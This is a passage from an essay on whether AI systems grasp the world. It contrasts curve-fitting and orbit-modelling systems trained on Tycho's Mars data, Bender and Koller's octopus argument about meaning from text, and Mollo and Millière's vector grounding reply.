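He illustrates this with two systems that learned from Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One fitted curves to the planet's position in the sky on each date. It reproduced the observations and filled in the gaps between them, but nothing in it showed the shape of the orbit. The other assumed that planets move round the Sun in ellipses and only had to find the right one. It put the orbit's eccentricity, a measure of how far it departs from a circle, at 0.096, compared with the modern figure of 0.093.

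As Freeborn acknowledges, much of Kepler's insight was built into the second system. The comparison also puts the first system at a disadvantage, because the main dataset had only 12 observations. It shows that a system can predict positions without finding the orbit, but it gives little evidence about what a much larger system would find with much more data.

### Words and things

Freeborn mostly leaves language models aside because he thinks they raise two separate questions, whether a system understands human language and whether understanding the language gives it an understanding of the world the language describes. A circuit that matches pronouns with nouns bears on the first question but hardly on the second. In Othello the bridge principle is easy to state, since "C5" names a square, but nobody could write out a table that connects English words with everything they are about.

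In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that no system can get from text alone to what the text means. They imagined two people, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and eventually starts answering in place of one of them. Its small talk is convincing. But then the person on the other island writes that a bear is chasing her and asks what she can do with some sticks. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, so it can't help. The argument behind the story is roughly this:

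1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to something outside language, namely what a speaker wants to convey with it.
2. Someone who has only text has the expressions, but not the things outside language.
3. So nobody can learn what expressions mean from text alone.

The story's prediction about replies now looks wrong. Language models give sensible advice about bears, because their training text contains far more about bears than two islanders' messages would. But good replies don't refute the argument about meaning, just as they don't refute Searle's argument.

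Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reply to this kind of worry in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2025). On their view, an internal state is about something in the world if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about that thing through a chain of causes, and it must have been selected for doing so. Text can supply the chain, since people write about the Golden Gate Bridge because of the bridge. Training is a kind of selection, because it keeps the internal states that help. Selection also explains how a model can be wrong, which correlation alone can't explain. If a state's function is to stand for the bridge, it is an error for the state to be active for something else, as happened when Claude described itself as a bridge.

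Learning from texts doesn't by itself make someone's thoughts be about texts. If every guidebook gave the wrong year for the bridge's opening, a schoolgirl who learned the year from them would have a false belief about the bridge, rather than a true one about the guidebooks. A model would learn the wrong year too, but that wouldn't by itself show that its states are about what people write, even though training selects them for predicting text. The objection that they are about text also has less force against a model such as Claude 3 Sonnet, which learned from pictures as well, since the bridge itself helped to cause every photograph of it.

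Mollo and Millière's reply seems to show that learning from text doesn't rule out a connection with the world, but it doesn't show that any particular model has one. Suppose somebody invented a game with the same rules as Othello, but played with lamps that change colour. The lists of moves would be the same, so a model trained on them would be the same too, and nothing in the model would make its board represent discs rather than lamps. The traveller had a similar problem with her friend's photograph of a notice at an unnamed station. Her friend could solve it by sending the name of the town, but only because she already connected some names with places. Bender and Koller deny that a system trained only on text has any such connections to start from.
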